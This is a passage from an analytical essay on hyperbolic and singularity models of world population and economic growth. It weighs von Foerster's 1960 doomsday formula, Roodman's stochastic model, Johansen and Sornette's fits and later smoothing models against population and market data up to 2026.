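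The break may be less sharp than it looks, because the speed-up may have begun by 1500. Kremer puts the population that year at 425 million. At that size the earlier curve implies growth of 0.075 percent a year, but in his data the population grew at 0.25 percent a year over the following century. Yakovenko attributes the speed-up to the industrial revolution and fossil fuels, but in the discussion of his post Garfinkel notes that coal mattered little until the nineteenth century. The arrival of potatoes and maize in the Old World, a one-off event, is a better candidate for the cause of the early part.

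Yakovenko's pre-1800 figures also come from HYDE. Roodman declined to use an earlier version of that database because much of what it adds to the older estimates is interpolation, and interpolated points can be mistaken for extra evidence.

### Hyperbolic growth without any feedback

The mathematician Georgy Karev proved in 2005 that a population can grow hyperbolically even if nobody in it affects anybody else. Suppose that the world consists of many groups, each growing exponentially at its own constant rate g. At the start, time zero, there are many slow groups and few fast ones, with the number of people at each rate proportional to e^(−g·t_c). A group growing at rate g multiplies by e^(gt) in t years. Adding up all the groups gives

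L(t) = L₀·t_c·∫ e^(−g·t_c)·e^(g·t) dg = L₀·t_c/(t_c − t),

where the integral runs over all g from zero to infinity. This is exactly the hyperbola. Average growth accelerates because the fast-growing groups make up an ever larger share of the total.

The singularity depends on some groups having arbitrarily high growth rates. If no group can grow by more than 4 percent a year, total growth a century before t_c is 0.93 percent a year, compared with 1 percent for the hyperbola. The curve looks hyperbolic for most of its history, but at t_c growth is only 2 percent a year instead of becoming infinite.

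Taken literally, this account of the last two thousand years is not believable. With a population of 170 million in AD 1 and a singularity in 2026, the formula implies that the groups growing faster than 1 percent a year contained about a quarter of one person in AD 1. It also assumes that each group keeps the same growth rate for centuries, which real populations do not do.

Changing regional shares do still affect world growth. When one region starts to grow quickly, world growth barely changes at first, then rises as that region becomes a larger part of the total. A smooth acceleration in the world figures could therefore result from abrupt changes in different places at different times, so it does not by itself show that more people produced more inventions.

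### Roodman's model of world output

A curve fitted by least squares treats history as a smooth path with errors scattered around it. But a plague or a lucky invention alters everything that comes later. Roodman, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, put such shocks into the growth law itself. In the letters used so far, his equation is

dY = (r·Y^(1+d) + δ·Y)·dt + σ·Y^(1+d/2)·dW.

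The first term is the superexponential law that von Foerster and his colleagues applied to population. The second lets output decay at a constant rate when δ is negative, as things wear out and people forget what they knew. In the last term, dW is a step in a random walk and σ sets the size of the shocks. Roodman chose the power 1 + d/2 because it turns the equation into one that financial economists already know how to solve.

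Without shocks, output explodes if it starts above (−δ/r)^(1/d) and dwindles if it starts below. With shocks, either can happen from any starting point, so the model gives a probability of a singularity and a range of dates. Roodman fitted it to four versions of his data.

| Data | Exponent d | Median date of singularity | Chance of no singularity, seen from the first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 1 million BC, yearly after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 | 98% |
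| From 1 million BC, every ten years after 1950 | 0.63 | 2041 | 61% |
| From 10,000 BC, yearly after 1950 | 0.43 | 2073 | 15% |
| From 10,000 BC, every ten years after 1950 | 0.55 | 2047 | almost zero |

He mildly prefers the bottom row, partly because people before the invention of language may have followed different laws. The standard errors in that row are 0.05 for d and 8 years for the date. When output doubles, its growth rate rises by nearly half.

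Starting from output in 2019, Roodman's preferred model gives a chance of about 1 in 10^69 that no singularity ever occurs. This figure accounts only for random variation within the model, not for the far larger chance that the model is wrong. Roodman himself calls the prediction implausible, and takes it as a hint that the world economy is less stable than economists tend to assume.

The date is not very sensitive to errors in the ancient figures, but it is much more sensitive to recent data. Lowering all the ancient figures by the full HYDE margin moves the date to 2050, and raising them moves it to 2043. When Roodman stopped the series in 2000, the median date was 2031, and adding 19 more years of data moved it to 2047. Both dates are about 30 years after the end of the data. Johansen and Sornette's date similarly moved later with each new population estimate.

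Population and output also give different dates when he fits them separately. The median date for population is 2175, with a standard error of 48 years. He notes that a model with only one variable suits population less well, but the gap of more than a century between the two dates does not support the idea of a shared critical time.

To test how well the model predicts unseen data, Roodman refitted it repeatedly, each time using only the observations before a given year, and checked where that year's output fell in the predicted range. Output was high in the range for 1820, 1870 and 1913 and low for the years since 1960, so the model underpredicted growth during the industrial revolution and overpredicted it afterwards. The errors also came in runs, which would have a probability of 0.7 percent if the errors were independent. One would expect this pattern if growth had jumped once and then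 levelled off.

Roodman's formal comparison very strongly rejects constant exponential growth, but hardly anyone believes the economy has grown at the same rate for 12,000 years. The serious alternative is a small number of jumps in the growth rate, and he did not fit such a model.

### Garfinkel's objection and the replies

Garfinkel set out to compare two accounts of economic growth. Kremer had claimed that the growth rate rose in proportion to the size of the economy from the beginnings of farming until the twentieth century. Garfinkel's alternative was a single transition, in which the growth rate showed no particular trend until it rose over the few centuries around the industrial revolution.

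He fitted the population growth rate to a power of population, using data like Kremer's up to 1700. The estimated power was between −0.2 and 0.5, where 0 means exponential growth and 1 means hyperbolic growth. He put little weight on this result because he considered the data so unreliable. He also looked at archaeological studies that use the number of radiocarbon-dated remains as a measure of population. Several show a burst of growth when intensive farming began in a region, which is consistent with a history of jumps in growth. But he thought there was about a one in three chance that such data are useless for settling the question.

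In his reply to Garfinkel, Roodman argued that a power of 1 is the wrong thing to test, because any positive power leads to a singularity and his own estimate for output was 0.55. This is a fair point about what Garfinkel had refuted, but the evidence is still inconclusive. With a range that includes both zero and 0.5, we can't tell whether growth before 1700 was heading for a singularity.

In the comments on the post, Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, accepted that the figures between AD 1 and 1500 were too poor to show an acceleration, but thought that discarding them should mostly return people to their earlier beliefs. He preferred continuous acceleration because it needs fewer adjustable numbers and because three exponentials fit the data after 1500 terribly. Those data are the best available and show growth speeding up steadily.

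Garfinkel answered that a transition lasting several centuries would also look like steady acceleration while it was happening. He seems right about this, because data from inside the transition can't show whether it continued an older trend, and both men distrust the data that could. Christiano's argument about simplicity is a reasonable basis for expecting a smooth law, but it isn't evidence of one.

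Christiano and Roodman disagreed more about the past than about the future. Christiano concluded from history only that another acceleration was possible. Roodman accepted that growth may come in episodes, all of which may be over, but said he knew of no simple equation that generates them.

### Was there one world to model?

All of these models use a single number for the whole world, although it was not one connected society before 1500. Roodman's figures support Korotayev and Malkov's reply that most people lived in one connected zone. Eurasia accounts for most of the world total throughout, so leaving out the other continents hardly changes his results. The other continents also offer little chance of an independent check. The atlas has only seven estimates for the Americas before regular contact with Europe, too few for his method.

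Connected populations do not necessarily share every invention, however. Suppose the world consists of two equal halves that never meet, and each follows the hyperbolic law separately. If the total population is L, each half grows at the rate L/(2C). Once they begin to exchange ideas, both grow at L/C, so the growth rate doubles at the same total population.

Linking the Americas to the Old World would have had a much smaller effect, because their populations were very unequal. Even if the Americas had held a tenth of the world's people, growth would have risen by only about a fifth. Divisions within Eurasia matter more. By Korotayev and Malkov's own account, farming techniques took a few millennia to spread across Eurasia. Around AD 1 the population was doubling roughly every 1,200 years, so an invention could easily take longer to reach everyone than the population took to double.

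Better ships, roads and printing could therefore have raised growth by connecting people who were already there. A model that uses only total population would wrongly attribute that growth to the increase in population. Golosovsky (2018) makes a related objection in *Models of the World human population growth*, concluding that the models need to include geography. When growth feeds on itself and people spread out slowly, they gather in dense centres, and equations that assume an evenly spread population can predict stagnation where the centres thrive.

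### What the errors cannot remove

The long-run rise in growth rates survives all of this. In Kremer's figures, the population grew by 0.043 percent a year from 10,000 BC to 1700 and by 0.49 percent a year from 1700 to 1900. To make the rise as small as possible, we can halve the population for 10,000 BC, raise the one for 1700 by 25 percent and lower the one for 1900 by 5 percent. Growth would still be seven times as fast in the later period.

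The case for one smooth law with a known date is far weaker than the case for acceleration itself. Hanson's hyperbola gives 2004, Yakovenko's gives 2030 or 3130 depending on the period, and Roodman's equation gives 2047 for output and 2175 for population. Better statistics have clarified the assumptions behind these dates, but the dates still disagree. The evidence that growth accelerated is strongest for the centuries after 1500, and a single transition would explain that period about as well as a law operating since farming began.

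## How have the forecasts compared with events up to 2026?

In November 2026, the date of von Foerster's doomsday, the world had about 8.3 billion people, according to United Nations data cited in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026). The population was growing by a little under 1 percent a year. Every published curve with a singularity gives far more people and far faster growth, but the curves diverged from the actual figures at different times.

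### The 1960 formula

With the published constants, von Foerster's formula gives these populations for the middle of each year:

| Year | Formula | Actual | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion | −6% |
| 1975 | 3.6 billion | 4.1 billion | −11% |
| 1987 | 4.7 billion | 5.0 billion | −6% |
| 2000 | 7.0 billion | 6.1 billion | +15% |
| 2025 | 131 billion | 8.2 billion | 16 times too high |

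The formula gives a population of 96 billion for the start of 2025 and 205 billion for the end. The predicted population passed today's actual population in 2004.

On these totals, the formula did well for more than thirty years. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that it was relatively accurate through the 1980s and began to falter only around 1993. Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that in 1994, halfway to the predicted date, the real population was still ahead of the formula's prediction.

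Growth rates give a much earlier date for the departure. The actual rates below come from the years when the population reached 3, 4, 5 and 6 billion, and from the 2025 total.

| Period | Growth per year, formula | Growth per year, actual |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–1974 | 1.7% | 2.1% |
| 1974–1987 | 2.2% | 1.7% |
| 1987–1999 | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| 1999–2025 | 12% | 1.2% |

Population stopped following the hyperbola in the early 1970s, when its growth rate fell below the formula's. Because it had grown faster than the formula in the 1960s, its total stayed above the formula's for about twenty more years, and the change did not show in the totals until the 1990s.

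The growth rate peaked slightly earlier. Johansen and Sornette put the peak at 2.1 percent in 1970, while Hüsler and Sornette date it to 1964. By 2025 growth had fallen to 0.9 percent, according to Meanwhile's *Globe*, a website that displays World Bank data. At that rate the population takes 77 years to double. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, calculates that under the formula the population would have been doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025.

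### The 2001 population fits

The numbers below come from extending the 2001 curves further than Johansen and Sornette would have endorsed, but they show how far the world has moved from the fitted trend.

| | Singularity | Population in 2026 | Growth in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain power law | 2078 | 12 billion | 3.7% |
| Log-periodic fit | 2056 | 14 billion | 3–6% |
| Actual | none | 8.3 billion | 0.9% |

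The first two populations are approximate because the paper rounds its constants. With the printed constants, the plain power law gives 5.4 billion people for 1998, when there were about 5.9 billion. An exponent of 1.88 instead of 1.9 would remove most of that gap and raise the 2026 figure to 13 billion. In the log-periodic fit, the wave can raise or lower the total by about 8 percent.

The plain power law was already failing when the paper appeared. Its growth rate for 1998 is 2.4 percent, far above the real one. The log-periodic fit could do better, because a downswing of the wave slows growth for a while. Its growth rate is roughly

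(1.39 + 0.5·sin θ)/(t_c − t),

where θ is the phase of the wave, 1.39 is the exponent, and 0.5 is the wave's relative size, 0.08, multiplied by its frequency, 6.3. Since the sine is never below −1, growth can never be slower than 0.89/(t_c − t). With t_c at 2056, that minimum was 1.5 percent in 1998, about the average for the previous decade. So in 1998 the slowdown could still have been part of the wave.

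But the minimum rises as the singularity approaches, to 2 percent in 2012 and 3 percent in 2026. If the slowdown had been a downswing, growth would have had to pick up again soon after 1998, but it kept falling. This is good evidence that the slowdown was the beginning of the transition, as Johansen and Sornette said in their text, and that they were wrong to treat it as part of a wave in the formula they used to date the singularity.

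Demographers' forecasts were much more accurate over the same period. In early 2001 the United Nations published a medium projection of about 7.9 billion people for 2025, within 4 percent of the outcome. The projection used the country-by-country method that Johansen and Sornette had set aside.

### The Dow Jones

Johansen and Sornette extrapolated that the Dow Jones index would be at 36,000 to 40,000 in 2018–2020 and at 100,000 in 2026.

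The index ended 2020 at about 30,600. It first closed above 36,000 in November 2021 and above 40,000 in May 2024, so it was three or four years late. On 25 June 2026 it closed at 51,920.62, a record at the time, according to *Wall-Street-Schluss* (2026). Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December* (2026) put it at 50,935.33 on 1 December.

A much simpler forecast was more accurate, though an error of a factor of two after a quarter of a century is not terrible for a stock-market forecast. The Dow rose from 66 to 11,497 during the twentieth century, or 5.3 percent a year. Extending that constant rate from the end of 1999 gives about 46,000 for December 2026, which is 10 percent too low.

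The predicted acceleration has also not occurred. The index would have had to rise by about 15 percent a year to get from 38,000 in 2019 to 100,000 in 2026. It has risen by 7 percent a year since it first passed 36,000, and at that pace it would reach 100,000 around 2036. Inflation accounts for part of this growth. The index has more than quadrupled since the start of 2000, while American consumer prices have roughly doubled.

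### World output

Korotayev and Malkov published their curve for world output in 2012, after its singularity date of July 2005, so it was not a forecast. They fitted the curve only to data up to 1973, and it shows how sharply output departed from its earlier pattern.

On that curve, output grows at a rate of 2/(2005.56 − t), where t is the year. This is 6 percent a year in 1973, 13 percent in 1990 and 36 percent in 2000. Output on the curve grows 34-fold between 1973 and 2000, while actual output a little more than doubled. World growth had averaged nearly 5 percent a year during the postwar boom, close to the curve. Since then it has usually been around 3 percent, and output shrank in 2009 and 2020.

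So output and population stopped following their hyperbolic trends within a few years of each other. This is expected under the coupled model, because each variable's continued acceleration depends on the other. But it is weak support for the model, because the first oil crisis and the end of postwar reconstruction in Europe and Japan also came in 1973, and either could have slowed output independently of population.

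### The claim that growth had steadied

In 2011 Hüsler and Sornette thought that the population growth rate had stopped falling and settled at about 1.0 percent a year. At that rate, the population would grow from 6.8 billion in 2010 to more than 13 billion by 2079. They presented this as what would happen if nothing changed, but they also called official projections of around 9 billion optimistic.

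The forecasts of total population were too low. Growth of 1 percent a year from 6.8 billion gives 7.9 billion in 2025, but the actual population was 8.2 billion. Part of the difference comes from the starting point, since the United Nations later raised its estimate for 2010 to about 7 billion. Growing from 7 billion to 8.2 billion in fifteen years takes an average of 1.1 percent a year. If the rate ended at 0.9 percent, it must have begun at around 1.2 or 1.3 percent. Growth was therefore still slowing, and the apparent plateau in the growth rate was probably an artefact of the estimates available in 2011.

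The forecast for 2079 depends on this seemingly small decline. If growth stayed at 0.9 percent, the world population would still reach 13 billion that year, which hardly any demographer expects. The UN Population Division has issued no 2026 revision, so its latest projections are those of 2024, which draw on 1,910 censuses. *Global population to peak this century*, a summary by the International Institute for Sustainable Development, gives a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and a slight fall to 10.2 billion by 2100.

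Even this may be too high. The economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and a co-author at Northwestern University put the peak at 9 billion, in 2056, according to *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平，人口峰值将提前至2056年* (2026), an article from the Chinese news outlet 红星新闻. They estimate that world fertility has already fallen to about 2.2 children per woman or lower, which is roughly the level at which each generation is just large enough to replace the last. They studied data since 1950 from more than 200 countries and territories, and found 219 where fertility is still falling and none where it has clearly levelled off.

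The two projected peaks are thirty years apart, mainly because the forecasters disagree about whether fertility will stop falling. Hüsler and Sornette may prove right that 9 billion was too low, but 13 billion is well above both projections.

### How people judged the 1960 paper in 2026

DeGeurin calls von Foerster's estimate "dead wrong" but credits him for assuming that human ingenuity would keep the world mostly fed, which was the less popular view in 1960. Shendruk includes the paper in a collection of about 280 dated predictions of the end of the world, going back to a Jewish sect's expectations during the revolt against Rome in AD 66–70. She concludes that such dates are poor guides to the future but good records of what people feared at the time. This fits the paper's reception better than the paper itself, which, unlike most of the other predictions, gave a formula that anyone could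 check against a census before the predicted date.

*Science* later published a retrospective on the paper by the economist Javier Birchenall, "Demographic 'doomsday' misses the mark". According to Rocha, Birchenall explains what was new in the model and covers its early successes and eventual failure, but overlooks the joke. MacEachern also doubts that von Foerster and his colleagues believed in the date, though he thinks it helped them. He told Gibbs that most readers get lost in the mathematics, but that the fixed date and the talk of people being squeezed to death were unforgettable and helped the analysis spread.

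The formula still describes the past well. In *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, Yakovenko extrapolates from data up to 2023 to a singularity in 2030. That is only about three years later than von Foerster's date, though Yakovenko's curve covers three centuries and von Foerster's covered almost twenty centuries.

### Could the warning have failed?

Growth did change, and defenders of these papers say that the singularity was a correct warning. The subtitle of the 1960 paper is conditional, giving the date at which population would approach infinity "if it grows as it has grown in the last two millenia".

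The 1960 curve failed as an extrapolation in the early 1970s. Its warning that the trend must end before 2026 was correct, but the same warning would hold for any curve with a singularity, whatever the date and however poor the fit, because no planet can hold an infinite number of people. On Earth, something would surely have ended the trend long before the population reached the formula's 96 billion. Growth departed from the trend more than fifty years before von Foerster's date and about eighty years before 2052, so both dates count as successes if the trend only had to end before them.

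The warning from von Foerster and his colleagues can be tested because it included how population growth would end. They called for a deliberate halving of the birth rate, to little more than two children per family. The birth rate is now about half what it was in 1960, according to Shendruk. If Fernández-Villaverde's estimate is right, the world reached that family size almost exactly in their doomsday year. They had the right target, but no world authority enforced it, and couples in most countries reached it without compulsion.

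Johansen and Sornette made the specific claim that the transition had probably already begun. A recovery in population growth after 2001 would have proved them wrong, and none occurred, so the claim passed a real test. But the growth rate had already been falling for thirty years by 2001, and demographers who had never fitted a singularity expected it to keep falling, so the test does not favour Johansen and Sornette's theory over the demographers' view.

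Their date is much harder to test, because they did not specify which event would count as the change of regime. The growth rate peaked between 1964 and 1970, and fertility may have reached replacement level in 2026. The population itself may peak in 2056, according to Fernández-Villaverde, or in the mid-2080s, according to the United Nations. The 2056 estimate matches the singularity date in their best population fit, but it comes from falling fertility in individual countries, not from any acceleration in the total. With so many possible turning points, a forecaster could have named almost any decade between 1960 and 2090 and found a change of regime close to it.

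## How could finite size and friction smooth the transition?

Population growth has been slowing since about 1970, but the fitted curves have it speeding up until the middle of this century. Johansen and Sornette expected some readers to dismiss their theory for this reason, and answered that friction and the world's finite size have begun to round off the singularity. Physicists have equations for such effects, but Johansen and Sornette gave none for population. Their Dow Jones formula includes a time scale, 171 years in the best fit, but it changes the curve far from t_c and does not smooth the singularity.

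### Magnets and spinning coins

A magnet loses its magnetism above a critical temperature. Near that temperature, its atoms line up in patches whose typical width, called the correlation length, grows as a power law as the temperature approaches the critical point. In an infinitely large magnet, the patches would become infinitely wide, and the magnet would respond infinitely strongly to a weak outside field. In a sample of width W, no patch can be wider than W. Once patches fill the sample, the response stops following the power law and passes through a finite peak.

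In a simple model of a flat magnet, the correlation length is proportional to 1 divided by the distance from the critical temperature. It therefore reaches the sample's width, W, at a distance proportional to 1/W, so a sample twice as wide has a peak half as broad. The peak also lies slightly away from the true critical temperature, and this shift shrinks as W grows. Physicists can therefore test whether finite size causes the rounding by measuring samples of different sizes, but nobody can do this with the Earth.

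For friction, Johansen and Sornette's example is Euler's disk, a heavy toy disk that someone spins on a table like a coin. As the disk settles, the point where it touches the table runs round faster and faster. The disk's energy is proportional to its tilt, a, and the speed of the contact point is proportional to 1/√a. Keith Moffatt, a mathematician who works on fluids, analysed how the thin layer of air under the disk drains this energy. The loss is proportional to 1/a², so

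da/dt = −k/a², which gives a³ = 3k(t_c − t),

where k is a constant. The tilt shrinks as (t_c − t)^(1/3), and the speed diverges as (t_c − t)^(−1/6).

Friction brings about the singularity as well as stopping the acceleration, which is the only role Johansen and Sornette mention. Without friction, the disk would keep the same tilt and roll forever. Moffatt puts the singularity about 100 seconds after the start, and the disk departs from the formula only in the last few milliseconds, when the formula would require the disk's edge to fall faster than gravity can pull it.

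Even for a coin, it is hard to say which kind of friction matters. *Measurements of the finite time singularity of the Euler disk* (Leine, 2009) describes another calculation of air drag that gives an exponent of 4/9 for the tilt instead of 1/3. Other researchers spun coins in a vacuum and concluded that air was not the main source of friction. Moffatt replied that the viscosity of air hardly depends on its pressure, which would make the vacuum experiments inconclusive.

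### What could limit human growth?

The most obvious limit is the number of children people can have. If every woman had eight children at an average age of 28, and nearly all survived, each woman would leave four daughters. Population would quadruple every 28 years, or grow by about 5 percent a year. On von Foerster's curve, growth reaches 5 percent in 2007. A ceiling on births would have stopped the acceleration there, but the real growth rate peaked at 2.1 percent, well below that ceiling.

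Yakovenko proposes the human lifespan as the limit on hyperbolic growth. He measures the pace of growth by the growth time, 1 divided by the current growth rate, which on a hyperbola equals the time left until t_c. Ten thousand years ago the growth time was 2,800 years, so nobody would have noticed the change within a lifetime. Yakovenko compares the later acceleration to turbulence, in which large eddies break up into smaller ones in the same way at every scale until they are so small that viscosity stops them. He expects the hyperbola to fail similarly when the growth time gets close to a human lifespan. But a growth rate of 5 percent corresponds to a growth time of 20 years, so the growth time can be shorter than a lifetime. The comparison suggests a plausible time scale for the smoothing but gives no reason why growth must slow.

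Delays could also act as friction, because inventions take time to spread. Suppose that today's growth rate depends on the population D years ago:

dL/dt = L(t)·L(t − D)/C.

This equation has no singularity, however short the delay, because the growth rate depends on the population D years earlier and is finite as long as that population was finite. But slow adoption of technology can't explain why growth has slowed, since the growth rate in the equation keeps rising for as long as the earlier population was rising. With a delay of 25 years, the growth rate today would be about two and a half times what it was in 1970. The actual rate is less than half what it was then.

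A shortage of land or other resources can make growth slow down. The simplest way to include one is to restore the braking term that Johansen and Sornette dropped from the logistic equation, with a fixed ceiling M:

dL/dt = (L²/C)·(1 − L/M).

The percentage growth rate is now (L/C)(1 − L/M), which peaks when the population is half of the ceiling M. Growth peaked around 1970, when there were about 3.7 billion people, so the ceiling would be 7.4 billion, which the world passed about a decade ago. The ceiling might have risen since then, but in that case the equation can't predict anything until we know how fast it rises.

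Kapitza, a Russian physicist who modelled world population from the 1990s, rejects resource limits altogether as the cause of the slowdown. He argues that growth depends on how people create and pass on knowledge, and that it is slowing for reasons internal to society. In his account of the transition, birth rates fall as people become richer and healthier, the opposite of what one would expect if food or land were running out. *Human Population, Power, and CO2 Dynamics* (2026) instead makes energy the limit. In its data, energy use grew hyperbolically until 1970 and then slowed, and population growth slowed about a decade later. But the data come at ten-year intervals and the growth rate of population had peaked by 1970, so it is doubtful that energy use slowed first.

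Drozd-Rzoska and colleagues offer the closest analogy to finite size in a magnet. They compare the correlation length to the size of the groups in which people act together. These groups were once families and tribes, then grew through trade and politics, and now approach the size of the planet. This would explain why connecting more people no longer speeds up growth, but they don't measure this length, so one can't calculate when the rounding should have begun or check whether it began in 1966, when they say the hyperbola ended. *Hyperbolic Growth of the Human Population of the Earth* goes further and treats the demographic transition itself as a phase transition.

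### Eighty years, or 4 percent of the record

Johansen and Sornette measured how much the transition is smoothed by the gap between the peak in growth, in 1970, and the critical date of 2052. The gap is roughly 80 years, or 4 percent of the two thousand years that their data cover. They concluded that the transition is smooth but still fairly sharp on the scale of history.

The 80-year rounding for population is 4 percent of the two-thousand-year record, but that share depends on where the data begin. It is 0.7 percent of the 12,000 years since farming began, and 23 percent of the time since 1700, when Yakovenko's hyperbola starts. For Euler's disk, the rounding takes a few milliseconds out of 100 seconds, or less than a hundredth of a percent. Even on the two-thousand-year record, the rounding for population is proportionally hundreds of times wider.

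The transition also looks much larger when measured in people instead of years. World population was about 0.3 billion in the year 0, 3.7 billion in 1970 and 8.3 billion in 2026. More than half of the increase came after 1970, in the part of the curve that Johansen and Sornette regard as the rounded end.

### Two ways to smooth a hyperbola

Kapitza smoothed the number of people added each year. On the hyperbola L = C/(t_c − t), that number is C/(t_c − t)², which becomes infinite at t_c. He added the square of a cutoff time τ to the denominator:

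dL/dt = C/((t_c − t)² + τ²).

When t_c is much more than τ years away, τ² hardly matters and the curve is almost hyperbolic. At t_c the increase reaches a maximum of C/τ² people a year, and afterwards it declines exactly as it rose. Integrating gives

L = (C/τ)·arccot((t_c − t)/τ),

where arccot is the inverse of the cotangent and rises from 0 in the distant past to π in the distant future. Since the yearly increase is always positive, the population never falls. It approaches a limit of πC/τ, and it is at half of that limit at t_c.

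Kobelev and Nugaeva's *Will the Population of Humanity in the Future be Stabilized?* gives Kapitza's constants as C = 186 billion person-years, t_c = 2007 and τ = 42 years, where τ is what Kapitza took to be the average lifespan. These values give a population limit of 13.9 billion and a maximum yearly increase of 105 million. In the later paper, Kapitza moved t_c to 2000, took the lifespan as 45 years and expected the population to level off at 10 to 12 billion. His equation puts the population at t_c at half the limit, so with 6 billion people alive in 2000, only the top of that range agrees with it.

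Yakovenko smoothed the population itself. He replaced the time left, t_c − t, with the longest side of a right-angled triangle whose other sides are t_c − t and τ:

L = C/√((t_c − t)² + τ²).

The longest side is never shorter than τ, so L never exceeds C/τ. The formula squares t_c − t, which removes its sign, so it gives the same population a given number of years before and after t_c. The population therefore rises until t_c and then falls along a mirror image of its rise.

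With C = 263 billion, t_c = 2030 and τ = 32 years, the population peaks at 8.23 billion. It then falls to 5.8 billion by 2062, the level the formula gives for 1998, and to half its peak by about 2085. Yakovenko also has a version that includes the slow exponential growth of earlier centuries, in which the population eventually settles at 443 million, roughly the population in 1500.

He derives the same curve in a second way, by moving the singularity off the line of real dates. In the hyperbolic law he replaces L with a complex number whose size is the population and whose direction is an angle φ. The law then splits into

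dL/dt = L²·cos φ/C and dφ/dt = L·sin φ/C.

At first φ is nearly zero, cos φ is nearly 1 and growth is hyperbolic. The angle increases as people accumulate, and growth stops at 90 degrees. Beyond that, cos φ is negative and the feedback that increased the population now reduces it. Yakovenko suggests that φ corresponds to the carbon dioxide people have added to the air, although carbon dioxide needs a τ of 40 years. The equations show how a feedback could reverse, but he offers no evidence that carbon dioxide lowers births or raises deaths by the required amount.

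### Comparing the curves with the population in 2026

Statistics Times' *World population* (2026) gives United Nations figures of 8.232 billion people for 2025 and 8.301 billion for July 2026, an increase of 69 million. DataReportal's *Digital 2026* (2025) reports the same yearly increase up to October 2025. These figures are UN projections from 2024, so they would be slightly too high if births have fallen faster than expected. The table compares the UN figures with both versions of Kapitza's curve, using a limit of 12 billion for the later one, and with Yakovenko's simpler formula.

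| | Kapitza, τ = 42 | Kapitza, τ = 45 | Yakovenko, τ = 32 | Estimate or UN projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population in mid-2026 | 8.9 billion | 8.0 billion | 8.2 billion | 8.3 billion |
| People added per year, 2026 | 87 million | 63 million | 28 million | 69 million |
| Fastest growth | 1.7% in 1989 | 1.6% in 1981 | 1.6% in 1998 | 2.1% around 1970 |
| Population in 2085 | 11.7 billion | 10.1 billion | 4.1 billion | 10.3 billion |

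The UN's population figure for 2026 is already above the peak of Yakovenko's curve. This is only weak evidence against his curve, because he fitted it to World Bank figures, which run slightly lower than the UN's. The yearly increase is a better test, since a steady gap between the two databases doesn't affect it. On his curve, growth should have fallen to about 0.5 percent in 2025, but it was 0.9 percent in World Bank data. The population is still growing by 69 million people a year, and it would have to stop growing within four years to peak in 2030.

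Yakovenko thinks Kapitza's curve fails. He plots 1/L against time, which turns a hyperbola into a straight line that reaches zero at the critical date t_c. The data from 1700 to 2000 give a t_c of 2030. On Kapitza's curve, the yearly increase should peak at t_c, but it had already peaked before Kapitza moved the date to 2000. Yakovenko concludes that the two dates can't be reconciled.

That overstates the conflict, because 1/L is not quite a straight line on Kapitza's curve. A line through its values for 1900 and 1960 reaches zero in 2023, although t_c is 2007. The curve can therefore look like a hyperbola whose singularity comes later than t_c. Kapitza's first version is 7 percent too high for 2026, while his later version is 3 percent too low and comes close to the UN's projection for 2085. But he chose the later version's constants after growth had already slowed, so its accuracy since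 2000 is only a modest test of the model.

In every curve, the growth rate peaks at 1.6 or 1.7 percent, which is lower than the actual peak and about 10 to 30 years later. This suggests that something other than gradual smoothing ended the rise in the growth rate.

A curve with no singularity also fits the recent population totals. *Human Population, Power, and CO2 Dynamics* uses a logistic curve for 1990 to 2020, with a ceiling of 12.1 billion. Extended to 2026, it gives 8.33 billion people and an increase of 75 million a year. It has three adjustable constants and only four data points, so the good fit to those points means little. But the curve shows that we can't tell from the population since 1990 whether the earlier growth was heading for a singularity.

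Drozd-Rzoska and colleagues join a hyperbola that ends in 1966 to a second curve, without using a cutoff time. On the second curve, population is proportional to (t − 1919)^1.1. They call this "reversed criticality" because growth slows with distance from a singularity in the past. The second curve is almost a straight line and has no upper limit. It predicts an increase of about 85 million people in 2026, so it too is beginning to diverge from the actual slowdown in population growth.

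### Could innovation keep restarting growth?

The physicists Luis Bettencourt and Geoffrey West and their colleagues have a different account of how growth avoids a singularity, which they developed for cities. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Save 2050*, a proposal for a worldwide forecasting system, summarise it. Larger cities produce more wealth and more inventions per person, while needing less infrastructure per person. If output rises as L^(1+d) and the cost of maintaining the city rises in proportion to L, then a city grows according to

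dL/dt = rL^(1+d) − L/T,

where 1/T is the rate at which the city would shrink if it produced nothing. A small city shrinks because maintenance costs more than it earns. A city above a certain size grows ever faster and reaches a singularity at a finite date.

Before that date, the city runs short of what it needs to keep growing. A major innovation, such as a new source of energy or a new way of organising work, changes the constants in the equation and begins another cycle. For a city well above the threshold, the new cycle lasts about 1/(d·g), where g is the city's growth rate when the cycle begins. If each cycle begins with faster growth than the last, the innovations must come more and more often.

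A sequence of ever shorter innovation cycles can have a singularity of its own, like Roodman's endless series of ever faster growth modes. If the first cycle lasts 100 years and each later one lasts 80 percent as long as the one before, infinitely many cycles fit into 500 years. Innovation could then postpone the singularity many times without removing it, unless the cycles stop getting shorter.

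Johansen and Sornette were more pessimistic about innovation. They thought another invention of the familiar kind, even one that opened up the mineral wealth of the oceans, would not help, because such inventions drive the acceleration. In the reset model, each innovation does help, but for a shorter time than the one before.

West has applied the city equation to the whole world. Yakovenko objects that the equation has a threshold below which populations collapse, while the world's population grew even when it was a few million. Cities also grow by attracting people from elsewhere, which the world can't do. *Human Population, Power, and CO2 Dynamics* gives a version without a threshold, in which the hyperbola is the outline of many overlapping S-shaped growth curves. Each curve levels off as the next begins, and later curves are steeper.

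If the industrial wave ran from about 1700 to 1970, it lasted 270 years. A shorter wave should follow, but population growth has fallen for more than half a century without a new acceleration. This counts against any version of the idea in which the next wave must begin as the last one ends, but it doesn't refute the idea as a whole, since nobody has said how long the pause between waves may be.

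### What might come after

The fitted curves give no information about the world after t_c, so Johansen and Sornette turned to scenarios. In the worst one, humanity enters a long recession as it destroys the environment it depends on. A rich minority retreats behind walls, and terrorism grows.

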